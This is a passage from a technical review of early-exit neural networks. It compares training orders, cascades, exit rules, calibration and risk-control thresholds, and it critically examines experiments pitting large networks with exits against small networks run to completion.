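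Wołczyk and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and give each head the previous head's raw scores along with the features from its own layer. They then combine the predictions of all the heads so far in a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. A class can score highly only if every head gives it a reasonable probability, so one confident but mistaken head is less likely to stop the computation. During training, they block each head's gradient from changing the heads before it, because the early heads became much worse without this block.

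On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 with these heads reached 62.1% accuracy with half of the original computation, against 57.2% with independent heads. With three quarters of the computation, it matched the original network's 68.4%. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 scored 76.3% with its full computation budget and 54.9% with half, only 1.1 points better than with independent heads. Combining the heads also fails when they all make the same mistake. Wołczyk and colleagues show birds that the early heads classified as aeroplanes, apparently because of the blue sky and the sharp grey outlines.

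### What to train first

*Zero Time Waste* trains the backbone (the main network without its exit heads), then freezes it while training the heads. Kubaty and colleagues call this disjoint training and compare it with joint training, which trains everything together from the start. They also propose a mixed order, which trains the backbone alone and then trains it together with the heads. The table gives test accuracy with the network's average computation capped at a given share of the backbone's. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

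| Network and data | Training order | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet | Backbone, then heads only | 10.2 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
| | Everything together | 50.1 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| | Backbone, then everything | 49.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Backbone, then heads only | 56.7 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| | Everything together | 65.9 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
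| | Backbone, then everything | 65.9 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

A frozen backbone is nearly useless when little computation is allowed, because its early layers never learned to support a classifier. Joint training fixes the early exits but lowers ViT-S's accuracy at full computation by two points. Mixed training keeps nearly all of joint training's gains at the early exits and of the frozen backbone's accuracy at full computation. Rescaling the gradients with Gradient Equilibrium improved joint training by up to 0.7 points but did not help mixed training. Kubaty and colleagues found that the middle heads had the most influence on the weights in joint training and the deeper heads in mixed training, which would explain why mixed training preserves accuracy at the final exit. In one test, mixed training also needed fewer passes through the training data than joint training (1,166 versus 1,610).

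The same experiments include a smaller transformer, ViT-T, that reaches 71.6% accuracy on ImageNet when it runs to completion. Kubaty and colleagues don't give FLOPs, but a ViT-S of the usual width uses roughly four times as much computation as ViT-T, so a quarter of the larger model's computation should be about equal to all of ViT-T's. With that budget, the larger model reached only 50.1% even with the best of the three training orders, more than 20 points below ViT-T.

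Freezing still makes sense when a pretrained network took a lot of computation to train and has to keep its full accuracy. ViT-B, a larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100, scored 89.95% at full computation with a frozen backbone and 88.23% with the mixed order. With 35% of the computation, it scored 28.5% with the frozen backbone and 73.4% with the mixed order. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) freezes the backbone for small devices, so each head's gradient changes only that head.

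The best choice of head also depends on the training order. With a frozen backbone, Kubaty and colleagues gained up to 7.6 points on a small budget by enlarging the heads, which then do some of the processing that the early layers don't. In mixed training, larger heads lowered accuracy at all but the smallest budget. A head can also reuse the network's own later layers, which adds no weights, but *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) found that such heads had clearly lower test accuracy on CIFAR-10 than heads with their own weights. In *One Model, Many Latencies* (2026), on removing noise and other damage from speech, sharing helped at the start of training. Separate output modules for each exit hindered learning, so the researchers first trained one shared module, then copied it to every exit and let the copies diverge.

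### What shared layers cost in accuracy

The 2023 experiments on BERT also compared each exit with a separate model of the same depth. For an exit after layer 4, for example, the researchers cut BERT off after four layers, added a head, and trained this shorter model with no other heads. They did this for two sizes of BERT and two of DeBERTa, a related model, on seven text classification tasks with at most 6,000 training examples each.

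The separate classifiers scored 2.3 points higher on average than those in the early-exit model. For the earliest exits, the gap was 3.5 points in BERT and 7.0 in DeBERTa. The two versions of each classifier had the same layers and starting weights, so the extra gradients in the early-exit model probably caused the gap.

Nevertheless, early exit gave the better trade-off between speed and accuracy over most of the range. An input that stops after layer 6 of an early-exit model has passed through 6 layers, whereas with separate models it would also have passed through the 1-layer and 4-layer models, for a total of 11. An input that needs all 12 layers passes through 23 when the models are separate. The separate models were better only when average computation was at most about a quarter of the full model's, where most inputs stop at the first or second classifier and little work is repeated.

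SWEET addresses this by updating each layer using only the gradient from the next head at or above it. With heads at layers 4 and 6, for example, the head at layer 6 updates only layers 5 and 6. Later heads still use the features from the early layers but can't change them. SWEET raised the score of the first exit by 3.4 points in BERT and 6.2 in DeBERTa, but lowered the scores of the last two exits by about 0.9 points on average. In three of the four models, ordinary early exit was still better when the budget was large. SWEET therefore suits systems that stop most inputs very early, while mixed training works better for medium and large budgets.

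### Separate models in a cascade

A cascade avoids the conflict because each model has its own weights, but a hard input requires the full computation of every model it passes through.

Lebovitz, Cavigelli and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Inference With Model Cascades*, tested this with existing ImageNet classifiers and no new training. From 668 models, they kept the 27 with the best accuracy for their computation and tried all 351 pairs. Their baseline was demanding because it included random mixtures of two fixed models. At equal accuracy, two-model cascades cut average computation by a factor of more than 1.9 between 80% and 86% accuracy, and of almost 3.1 above 86%. Three-model cascades cut it by a factor of 4.4 above 87%. The savings held on the ImageNet test set and mostly held on a newer set of photographs, on which all the models were less accurate.

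This is good evidence that unequal computation across inputs can beat a well-chosen fixed network. Cascades worked best when the two models were close in accuracy but far apart in computation, as they are near the top of the accuracy range, where each extra point takes much more computation. Near 78% accuracy the advantage almost vanished, because a single MobileNetV3 was already unusually good at that level. Lebovitz and colleagues also compare their cascades with published results for exits inside a ResNet-50, which lost 5.7 to 10.4 points of accuracy for a 25% cut in computation. That comparison favors the cascades, which could use the best models available, while the exits were added to a frozen older network.

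Wang and colleagues use the same idea in TinySaver, which puts a tiny model in front of a large one. They first attached exits of various sizes to ConvNeXtV2-tiny, an image classifier, but none was as accurate as an independent model that used the same computation. To choose the tiny model, they find the largest share r of inputs, starting with those it is most confident about, on which it is at least as accurate as the large model. If the tiny model uses C_S computation per input and the large one uses C_B, the saving is r − C_S/C_B as a fraction of the large model's computation.

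For MaxViT-large, which reaches 84.83% on ImageNet with 42.80 billion FLOPs, TinySaver cut the average to 9.04 billion, a 79% saving, with no loss of accuracy. The saving is only about 40% compared with Swin-base, another fixed network in the same tests, which is more accurate (85.15%) and uses 15.13 billion FLOPs. Wang and colleagues also report a 92% saving over MaxViT-large if the user accepts a loss of up to one point, but the cascade adds little here, since the tiny model alone would save 94% and lose 1.3 points. Adding exits inside the large model after the tiny one brought little further gain.

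Cascades have remained competitive since then. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole et al. (2025) report a threefold reduction in the cost of renting cloud hardware. For language models priced per request, their method's average price was 2 to 25 times lower than that of the best earlier cascades. These savings in money may not match the savings in FLOPs.

### When sharing layers is worth it

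Suppose an early-exit network and a cascade both spend F₁ on their first answer and F on a full run of the large network. The early-exit network passes on a share p of its inputs and the cascade a share p′, chosen so that both reach the same accuracy. Their average costs are

early exit: F₁ + p(F − F₁)  and  cascade: F₁ + p′F.

The cascade uses less computation if p′/p is below 1 − F₁/F. If the first stage takes a quarter of the large network's computation and the exit head passes on 40% of inputs, the small separate model must pass on fewer than 30%. If the first stage takes only 2% of the computation, as with the tiny model that Wang and colleagues put in front of the largest ConvNeXtV2, passing on 39% instead of 40% is enough. The better accuracy of a separate model easily makes up for repeating so little work.

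Sharing layers is therefore most useful when the large network is only a few times larger than its first stage, or when there are many stages and a cascade would start again from the input at each one. A network with twice the computation of the small network it is compared with, and an exit a quarter of the way up, meets the first condition, but its first exit must still be accurate enough after training. If the large network is fifty times the size of a good small model, a cascade is the better starting point.

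## How to decide when an input may stop

Training can make the first exit more accurate, but the computation saved still depends on which inputs stop there. An exit rule can't check whether a prediction is right, so it must use numbers that the network has already computed or can compute with little extra computation.

### The main exit rules

An input usually stops at the first exit where the largest softmax probability passes a threshold. In an image classifier, this check adds almost no computation because the exit head already computes the class scores. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) uses this rule, but if no prediction, including the last, passes the threshold, the network returns the most confident of all its predictions.

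Teerapittayanon and colleagues used entropy instead, stopping an input at an exit when the entropy of its prediction fell below that exit's threshold. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Two predictions with the same largest probability can have different entropies. If one class has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when a second class has the other 0.4, and 1.50 when eight classes share it equally. Another common score is the gap between the two largest probabilities.

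The choice among these scores often matters little. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) compared them on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. For the same permitted loss of quality, the average exit depth fell by 33.7% with the largest probability, 35.5% with the gap and 36.0% with entropy.

A patience rule stops an input when enough successive exits agree, without using their probabilities. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version in which a counter goes up by one whenever an exit predicts the same class as the exit before it, and returns to zero when they differ. The input stops when the counter reaches a preset number. At equal speed, this rule was more accurate than the entropy and softmax rules on two language-understanding tasks.

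The disadvantage is that inputs cannot leave before a minimum depth. Zhou and colleagues set the required count to six in a 12-layer model, so no input could leave before the seventh layer and the speed-up could not exceed about 1.7 times. A large network that has to release two thirds of its inputs a quarter of the way up cannot use such a setting. *EPEE* (2025) adds an entropy test so that very easy inputs can leave before the counter reaches the required count.

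A learned gate is a small extra module trained to output "stop" or "continue". *Jointly-Learned Exit and Inference for a Dynamic Neural Network* (2023) attaches gates and exit heads to a frozen network and trains the gates and heads together. An input that stops at the fifth exit has passed through five heads and five gates, so the gates have to be tiny to keep the added computation low.

In language models, the exit rule can determine whether early exit saves any FLOPs. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a softmax rule must score all of them at every exit. With a state of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes about 100 million FLOPs per exit, while a linear gate that reads the state directly takes about 2,000. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) tested both rules on a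 model with eight decoder layers (the layers that write the output). At one setting for summarising news, the softmax rule used an average of 5.73 layers but more than doubled the decoder's FLOPs. The decoder still ran 1.41 times faster, because the next layer can start while the softmax is running. The linear gate used an average of 7.16 layers and slightly fewer FLOPs than the full decoder.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

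A confidence threshold of 0.9 ensures that about 90% or more of the accepted predictions are right only if the exit is well calibrated, meaning that among predictions made with 70% confidence, for example, about 70% are correct. Modern networks are usually overconfident, so a confidence rule lets inputs stop too soon.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

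ECE = sum over bins of (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 images fall into a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 into a bin with average confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.45. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Mofakhami and colleagues measured the ECE at every exit of their small and large MSDNets on CIFAR-100:

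| Exit | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| 5 | – | 0.107 |
| 6 | – | 0.102 |
| 7 | – | 0.119 |
| 8 | – | 0.139 |

Calibration error grows with depth, and at the last exit it reaches 0.139 in the large network and 0.117 in the small one. Calibration matters least there, however, because every input that reaches the last exit must stop regardless of confidence. The large network is better calibrated than the small one at each of the first four exits.

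Calibration matters more for the large network for two other reasons. First, its calibration error varies more from exit to exit, so a confidence of 0.8 means something different at the first exit than at the seventh, and a single threshold can't suit both. Second, it has to release most of its inputs early to match the small network's computation, while a small network that runs to completion gives the same answers regardless of its calibration. Calibration error can be much larger in other architectures. In a 12-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the ECE rose from 0.051 at the first layer to 0.254 at the fifth and 0.299 at the last, although accuracy improved by only one point between the fifth and the last.

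Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides the raw scores at an exit by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing which class comes first. The engineer fits one T per exit on validation data.

### Stopping on measured accuracy

In Performance Control Early Exiting (PCEE), Mofakhami and colleagues look up how accurate each exit has been at a given level of confidence instead of applying the correction. For CIFAR-100, they hold out a tenth of the training images and run them through every exit. At each exit, they sort these images into 50 bins by confidence and record the share of correct predictions in each bin. A new image stops at the first exit where the accuracy recorded for its bin reaches the target.

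Suppose the target accuracy is 73% and an image has a confidence of 0.81 at the first exit (these numbers are invented). A plain confidence rule with a threshold of 0.73 would stop it there. But only 69% of the held-out images with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.82 at this exit were classified correctly, so PCEE sends the image on. At the second exit its confidence is 0.91, and 84% of the held-out images in that confidence bin were classified correctly, so PCEE stops it. The extra computation is one table lookup per exit.

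Some bins contain very few images, so their measured accuracy is unreliable. A smoothed version first replaces each held-out image's result, right or wrong, with the average result of the 150 images closest to it in confidence, and then fills the bins.

On CIFAR-100, with a target accuracy of 73%, the large MSDNet reached 73.97% with smoothed PCEE and used 3.02 layers on average. Plain confidence with a threshold of 0.73 used 2.43 layers but reached only 72.72%, below the target. Temperature scaling improved the confidence rule, but the rule remained slightly worse than PCEE. Combining temperature scaling with PCEE worked best at most thresholds.

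These comparisons use equal thresholds, but PCEE used about a quarter more layers. On CIFAR-10, where the computation was nearly equal, PCEE with a target of 75% reached 92.31% accuracy using 11.88 million FLOPs, and plain confidence with a threshold of 0.85 reached 92.55% using 11.72 million. A better-chosen confidence threshold therefore did as well as PCEE, at least on that data set. PCEE's main advantage is that an engineer can set one accuracy target and use it at every exit. Searching for a separate confidence threshold at each of eight layers, with ten candidates per layer, means 100 million combinations.

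The target is not a formal guarantee. Each bin that lets images stop must meet it, so most of the images that stop come from bins well above it. The images that run to the last layer have no such minimum. The recorded accuracies also come from all the held-out images, but a later exit receives only the images that earlier exits passed on, which are probably harder. Accuracy still stayed above the target in the CIFAR-100 tests.

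When a network is underconfident, plain confidence keeps inputs for too long. Mofakhami and colleagues found this in a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet that was underconfident at most of its layers. Plain confidence reached higher accuracy than PCEE but used more computation, and the trade-off between accuracy and computation was almost the same for both. MSDNet on ImageNet behaved similarly. With a target accuracy of 74%, plain confidence reached 75.08% using 2.82 layers on average, and PCEE reached 74.39% using 2.56.

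### Inputs that no exit gets right

Better calibration does not always lead to better exit decisions. A classifier that gives each of two equally common classes a probability of 0.5 on every input is calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate easy inputs from hard ones.

Calibration also ignores whether later layers could correct a prediction. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) call an input futile if no exit classifies it correctly. A well-calibrated network has low confidence in such an input at every exit, so the input passes through every layer. The ideal rule stops an input when the current prediction is right or when no later prediction would be. The researchers calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then multiplied the temperatures of its intermediate exits by 0.3 to make them overconfident. The overconfident network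 had a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated one.

They then trained a small network at each exit to predict the ideal decision from the five largest probabilities at that exit and at the earlier ones. This added about 0.001% to the FLOPs of a ResNet-34. The table shows accuracy when average computation is capped at a given share of the full network's.

| Network and data | Exit score | 25% | 50% | 75% |
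|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Plain confidence | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 |
| | Learned predictor | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | Plain confidence | 39.67 | 71.03 | 80.19 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 39.40 | 72.04 | 80.34 |
| | Learned predictor | 40.18 | 72.45 | 80.41 |

The gain is nearly two points for MSDNet on the smallest budget, where a large network has to compete with a small one. For ViT-S it is half a point, and no exit score can make up for early layers that are right on only 40% of images. The predictor only partly closes the gap to the ideal rule, because it must predict whether later layers will succeed before they run.

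### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Risk control uses statistical methods to choose a threshold on validation data while accounting for chance variation in that data. The engineer sets a tolerance, such as at most 5 percentage points more errors than the full network makes, and the method finds the lowest threshold that meets it. These methods don't assume a particular data distribution or change the network's weights.

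Jazbec and colleagues adapted two of them to early exit. The first keeps the extra error within the tolerance ε on average over possible calibration sets. Let R be the extra error measured on n calibration examples, and let B be the largest loss one example can cause, which is 1 for a plain classification error. The threshold is the lowest one for which

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 100 calibration images and a tolerance of 5 points, R may be at most 4.05%, which allows four extra errors instead of five. The second method is stricter and keeps the extra error within the tolerance with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On ImageNet with the same settings, the first method skipped about 61% of the layers on average across four early-exit networks, and the second about 46%. Without labels, both methods can use the full network's predictions in place of the correct answers.

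A tolerance of 5 points is too loose for choosing between a large and a small network, since the large one's reported gains are below 2 points. With 100 images and a tolerance of 1 point, the formula allows no net extra errors. With 5,000 images it allows 49, close to the 50 errors that equal 1 point. The guarantee is also relative to the full large network, so it can't show that the large network beats a small one.

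Schuster and colleagues had already applied risk control to text generation in a system called CALM. Stopping early on one token can change all the tokens after it, so they set the tolerance on the whole output, measured against either the full model's text or reference answers. Their procedure tests thresholds from strict to lenient and calculates a p-value for each, which is roughly how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold broke the tolerance. It stops at the first threshold with a p-value above 5% and uses the one before it. In the simplest version, the p-value is exp(−2n(ε − R)²), where n is the number of calibration prompts, ε is the tolerance and R is the measured loss. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the measured loss is 0.02, the p-value is 0.17 for 1,000 prompts, which fails, and 0.03 for 2,000, which passes. CALM uses a tighter bound.

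With the same tolerance and probability, the second method of Jazbec and colleagues skipped more layers than CALM's procedure, especially with only 100 calibration examples. One reason is that it counts cases where an early exit is right and the last layer is wrong as gains, whereas CALM counts them as zero. However, it assumes that average accuracy improves from exit to exit, which was true of the networks they tested. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) found that, in a looped model, the selection procedure can even change which stopping method looks better.

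Both studies use one threshold for all exits. *SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a separate threshold at each exit of a vision network to limit the share of errors among the inputs accepted there. The guarantee covers each exit separately, and covering the network as a whole would require extending the method.

### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) tests what happens when they don't, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a captioning model's test images. For each noise level, the table gives the overlap between the model's captions and human ones (BLEU-4, higher is better), with the speed-up over the full model in brackets.

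| Method | Clean images | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 44.0 | 43.1 | 39.8 | 36.4 |
| CALM | 41.8 (1.46×) | 39.1 (1.55×) | 34.8 (1.63×) | 31.5 (1.72×) |
| *Fast yet Safe* | 42.5 (1.38×) | 39.6 (1.47×) | 36.0 (1.54×) | 32.7 (1.68×) |
| Adaptive threshold | 43.3 (1.72×) | 41.3 (1.70×) | 38.2 (1.77×) | 35.0 (1.81×) |

The two methods with fixed thresholds ran faster as the images got noisier, so the model stopped earlier on harder inputs. The gap between *Fast yet Safe* and the full model grew from 1.5 points on clean images to 3.5 with slight noise, then stayed about the same as noise increased further. Most of the total decline also occurred in the full model, and no exit rule can prevent that part.

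Bajpai and Hanawal's own method, in the last row, adjusts the threshold while the model is in use, choosing among ten values between 0.5 and 1. After each input, it scores the threshold it used by multiplying the model's confidence by a learned estimate of how reliable that confidence is, then subtracting a penalty for each layer. It favours thresholds that have scored well but occasionally tries the others. It needs no labels during use, but its reliability estimate comes from the original training data and could become wrong if the inputs change enough.

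Another approach corrects the calibration. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives more weight to calibration examples that are more common in use than in the calibration set. If a few examples get very large weights, the method needs a larger calibration set to give a useful bound. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. PCEE has the same weakness, and Mofakhami and colleagues suggest updating its accuracy records with fresh data, which would need new labels.

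### When an early answer is better than the last one

An exit rule can be more accurate than the full network because later layers sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kaya and colleagues call this destructive overthinking. In wasteful overthinking, an early prediction is already right and the remaining layers only repeat it. They froze the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier that is right on 59% of Tiny ImageNet, and attached six heads to its earlier layers. For 75% of the images, at least one of the seven predictions (the six heads' and the network's own) was right. The 16-point difference measures destructive overthinking, although some of it is probably chance, since predictions that switch between two classes from layer to layer will sometimes be right.

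In one of their examples, the first head recognises a banana from its overall shape, but the last layer classifies it as ice cream, apparently because of the exposed top of the fruit.

An exit rule can recover only part of this loss. When later layers changed a correct early prediction to a wrong one, the early prediction had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so a confidence rule usually passes these images to the later layers. Still, early exits raised the accuracy of a frozen VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from 70.9% to 72.5% while using at most three quarters of its computation. Some of that gain may come from the fallback to the most confident prediction.

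A model can grow more confident even as its errors increase. Zhou and colleagues found that in ALBERT, a 12-layer language model, the error rate on a paraphrase task rose after the tenth layer while the entropy of its predictions kept falling. Their patience rule, which stops at the first stable answer, raised ALBERT's average test score over eight tasks from 80.4 to 80.9 and ran 1.57 times faster. It did not improve BERT, whose accuracy on one of the larger tasks fell from 84.5% to 83.6%. They suspect this is because BERT's intermediate layers never fed an output layer during pretraining.

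Overthinking also means that an oracle does not always set an upper limit on accuracy. The oracle that Mofakhami and colleagues use stops at the first exit whose prediction matches the last layer's, so it repeats the full network's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the small MSDNet reached 71.81% with smoothed PCEE and 71.64% with this oracle, though the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

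In language models, misleading text in the prompt can cause overthinking. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) traces the errors caused by worked examples with false answers mainly to attention heads in the late layers, which copy information from earlier text. Switching off only those heads recovered almost as much accuracy as stopping early. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that, on most of its data sets, a model with early exit beat the full model when the context was harmful. At some thresholds, it also lost little accuracy when the context was helpful.

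## What direct tests on image classifiers found

Mofakhami and colleagues tested the claim about larger networks most directly. They trained small and large versions of the same image classifier and compared them at equal average FLOPs. On every data set, the large network with exits was more accurate than the small network run to completion. But on CIFAR-10, adding exits to the small network cut its FLOPs by about half without reducing its accuracy. By their figures, the large network is therefore the better choice only when the small one is not accurate enough.

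### Against a small network run to completion

Most of the tests used MSDNet, the classifier that Huang and colleagues designed around its exits. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the small MSDNet had four layers and the large one eight, each a block of convolutions that ends in an exit. For ImageNet, both networks had five exits, and the large one had more convolutions before each exit. The researchers also trained vision transformers (ViTs) with 6 and 12 layers on the two CIFAR sets. They held out 10% of the CIFAR training images and 4% of the ImageNet training images to set up the exit rules, and used one threshold for all of a network's exits. The large networks in the table stopped early under PCEE, which compares the accuracy measured at an exit for a given confidence with a target accuracy.

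| Network and data | Small, run to completion | Large, with exits, at no more FLOPs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.04% | 93.88% | 0.84 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.24% | 73.06% | 1.82 |
| MSDNet, ImageNet | 70.7% | 72.13% | 1.43 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 88.15% | 90.16% | 2.01 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 62.94% | 63.38% | 0.44 |

The large network loses part of its accuracy advantage when its average FLOPs must match the small network's. On ImageNet, the large network's last layer classified 75.51% of images correctly, 4.8 points more than the small network, but the advantage shrank to 1.4 points under this limit. About half of the advantage remained on CIFAR-100, and nearly all of it remained on CIFAR-10, where most images are easy.

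Exits could also have damaged the large network's later layers, as they did in the ResNet that Huang and colleagues tested. To check this, Mofakhami and colleagues retrained the CIFAR networks without intermediate exits. The last layer of the large MSDNet classified 94.23% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without exits and 93.86% with them. On CIFAR-100 it classified 74.71% correctly without exits and 74.85% with them. The small network's accuracy changed by about a quarter of a point, up on one data set and down on the other. Only the 0.37-point loss on CIFAR-10 stands out from the variation between training runs, and not by much. MSDNet's dense connections are meant to limit this kind of damage, so other designs may do worse. The ViT-S that Kubaty and colleagues trained jointly with its exits lost two points at full computation.

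### Against a small network that also exits early

In the table above, only the large network has exits. The appendix of the same paper has CIFAR-10 results for both MSDNets with exits, under PCEE and under the plain confidence rule. FLOPs are in millions per image.

| Exit rule and threshold | Small: accuracy | Small: FLOPs | Large: accuracy | Large: FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 0.75 | 91.86% | 7.98 | 91.69% | 9.22 |
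| Confidence, 0.85 | 92.30% | 8.73 | 92.55% | 11.72 |
| Confidence, 0.92 (large: 0.93) | 92.61% | 9.74 | 93.20% | 16.36 |
| PCEE, 0.75 | 92.32% | 10.13 | 92.31% | 11.88 |
| PCEE, 0.85 | 92.69% | 11.42 | 93.11% | 17.00 |
| PCEE, 0.92 (large: 0.93) | 92.93% | 12.98 | 93.75% | 25.30 |

At any accuracy that both networks reach, the small one uses fewer FLOPs. Under PCEE with a target of 0.75, they are equally accurate, and the small network uses 15% less computation. Comparing the networks in the other rows requires interpolation, by randomly mixing two neighbouring thresholds. With the confidence rule, the large network then needs about 11.0 million FLOPs for 92.30% accuracy, 12.1 million for 92.61% and 14.4 million for 92.93%, compared with 8.7, 9.7 and 13.0 million for the small network.

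The small network cannot exceed about 93% accuracy, however much computation it uses. The large network reaches 93.20% with 16.36 million FLOPs and 93.75% with 25.30 million.

These numbers also help show how much of the original gain came from exits and how much from size. The large network's 93.88% in the first table probably took slightly more than 25 million FLOPs, since 93.75% took 25.30 million. The small network's full run takes at least as much computation, so it must need at least about 25 million. With exits, the small network comes within 0.1 points of its full accuracy using 13 million. Exits alone therefore cut the small network's computation by about half. Using the large network instead gives up that reduction for 0.8 points of extra accuracy.

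The CIFAR-100 results show a similar division. The small MSDNet reached 71.81% accuracy with exits and 17.8 million FLOPs. The large one reached 72.97% with 39.8 million and 73.97% with 50.2 million. Since the large network's 73.06% in the first table must have used about 40 million FLOPs, the small network's full run probably uses at least that many. Compared with the small network with exits, the large one needs more than twice the computation to gain 1.2 points. These figures all come from smoothed PCEE, and the large network's lowest reported accuracy with that method is 72.97%, so they don't show which network would be more accurate at 18 million FLOPs.

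In the workshop version of the paper, Mofakhami and colleagues recommend early exit as a way to deploy larger models. The appendix figures support that recommendation when the goal is the highest accuracy within the small network's full computation, but not when the goal is to match the small network's accuracy with as little computation as possible. The comparison also leaves out a middle option, a six-layer MSDNet that the researchers trained and used to test how well PCEE controls accuracy. It might beat the eight-layer network at 17 million FLOPs.

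Other researchers already choose network size to suit the computation budget. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023), whose code Mofakhami and colleagues followed, trained small, medium and large MSDNets, all with exits, and used only one size for each range of budgets. It then corrected the confidence scores and combined the predictions of successive exits. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy, averaged over each network's range of budgets, by 0.16 points for the small network, 0.26 for the medium one and 0.47 for the large one. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.59, 0.86 and 0.98 points, in the same order. Comparisons that use uncorrected confidence scores may therefore understate a large network's accuracy, although a gain of half a point would not change the CIFAR-10 result for accuracies below 92.5%.

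### Whether larger networks answer correctly sooner

Mofakhami and colleagues explain the gain partly by saying that larger models reach a given accuracy "by exiting at very early layers, more so than a smaller model". If that were so, the early exits of the large network should be more accurate than those of the small one. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100, with every image stopped at the same exit, shows no such pattern:

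| Exit | Small MSDNet | Large MSDNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.61% | 65.08% |
| 2 | 69.02% | 66.59% |
| 3 | 70.92% | 69.24% |
| 4 | 71.40% | 71.67% |
| 5 | – | 73.01% |
| 6 | – | 74.17% |
| 7 | – | 74.68% |
| 8 | – | 74.92% |

The two networks are about equal at the first exit, but the small one is ahead at the second and third.

Layers in the two networks can require different amounts of computation. On CIFAR-10 with PCEE and a target of 0.75, both networks used 1.34 layers on average, but the small one used 10.13 million FLOPs and the large one 11.88 million. Some of the difference may come from images that continued to the large network's later layers. Some may also come from its early layers, because MSDNet drops its finest grids in stages, and a longer network probably keeps these computation-heavy grids for more layers. If so, a comparison at equal FLOPs would be even less favourable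 to the large network's second and third exits.

The CIFAR-10 results for the paper's oracle, which stops an image once an exit agrees with the last layer, support the same conclusion. The oracle used an average of 1.13 layers (28%) of the small network and 1.21 layers (15%) of the large one. Images therefore leave the large network after a smaller fraction of its layers, which may be what the explanation refers to, but not after fewer layers.

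The gain comes instead from the layers that the small network lacks, and from an exit rule that sends suitable images to them. If every CIFAR-100 image stopped at the large network's third exit, 69.24% would be classified correctly. With PCEE, the large network also used about three layers on average (3.02) but classified 73.97% correctly, because some images stopped after one layer and others used all eight. PCEE helps the small network less. Its second exit classifies 69.02% of images correctly, and with PCEE it reached 71.81% using an average of 2.10 layers. Only two layers remain after the second exit, and they add little accuracy.

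The first exit still matters, because the large network would lose its advantage if it needed two or three layers for the easiest images. But that exit only has to match the small network's first exit, as it does on CIFAR-100.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

Some of the reported numbers disagree. The accuracy of the small MSDNet's last layer on CIFAR-10 is 93.04% in the main comparison and 92.3% in the test of whether exits do harm. The oracle's accuracy, which by definition equals the last layer's, is 92.94%. These figures span 0.7 points, almost as much as the 0.84-point gain. The main comparison uses the highest figure, so the disagreement doesn't favour the large network, but it does show that differences of less than a point depend on the training run. Mofakhami and colleagues averaged the detailed CIFAR-100 results over three runs, and the small network's accuracy there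 had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points. The main comparison has no such error bars.

The transformer results are harder to interpret. The 12-layer ViT reached 90.16% on CIFAR-10 with early exit, but the ViT of the same size used to measure calibration classified only 79.25% of images correctly at its last layer. The two must have been trained differently, so the calibration measurements can't explain the gain in the main comparison. There are also no results for the 6-layer ViT with exits. Adding exits could shrink its 2.01-point deficit on CIFAR-10 or, at lower budgets, turn it into an advantage, as happened with MSDNet.

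The networks are also modest. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the large MSDNet's 75.51% accuracy on ImageNet is about what MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, reaches with 0.22 billion FLOPs. The held-out images used to set the exit rule came from the same source as the test images, whereas the images a classifier receives in use often come from a different one. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, although several have since compared adaptive classifiers with smaller fixed ones.

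### Vision transformers that run twice

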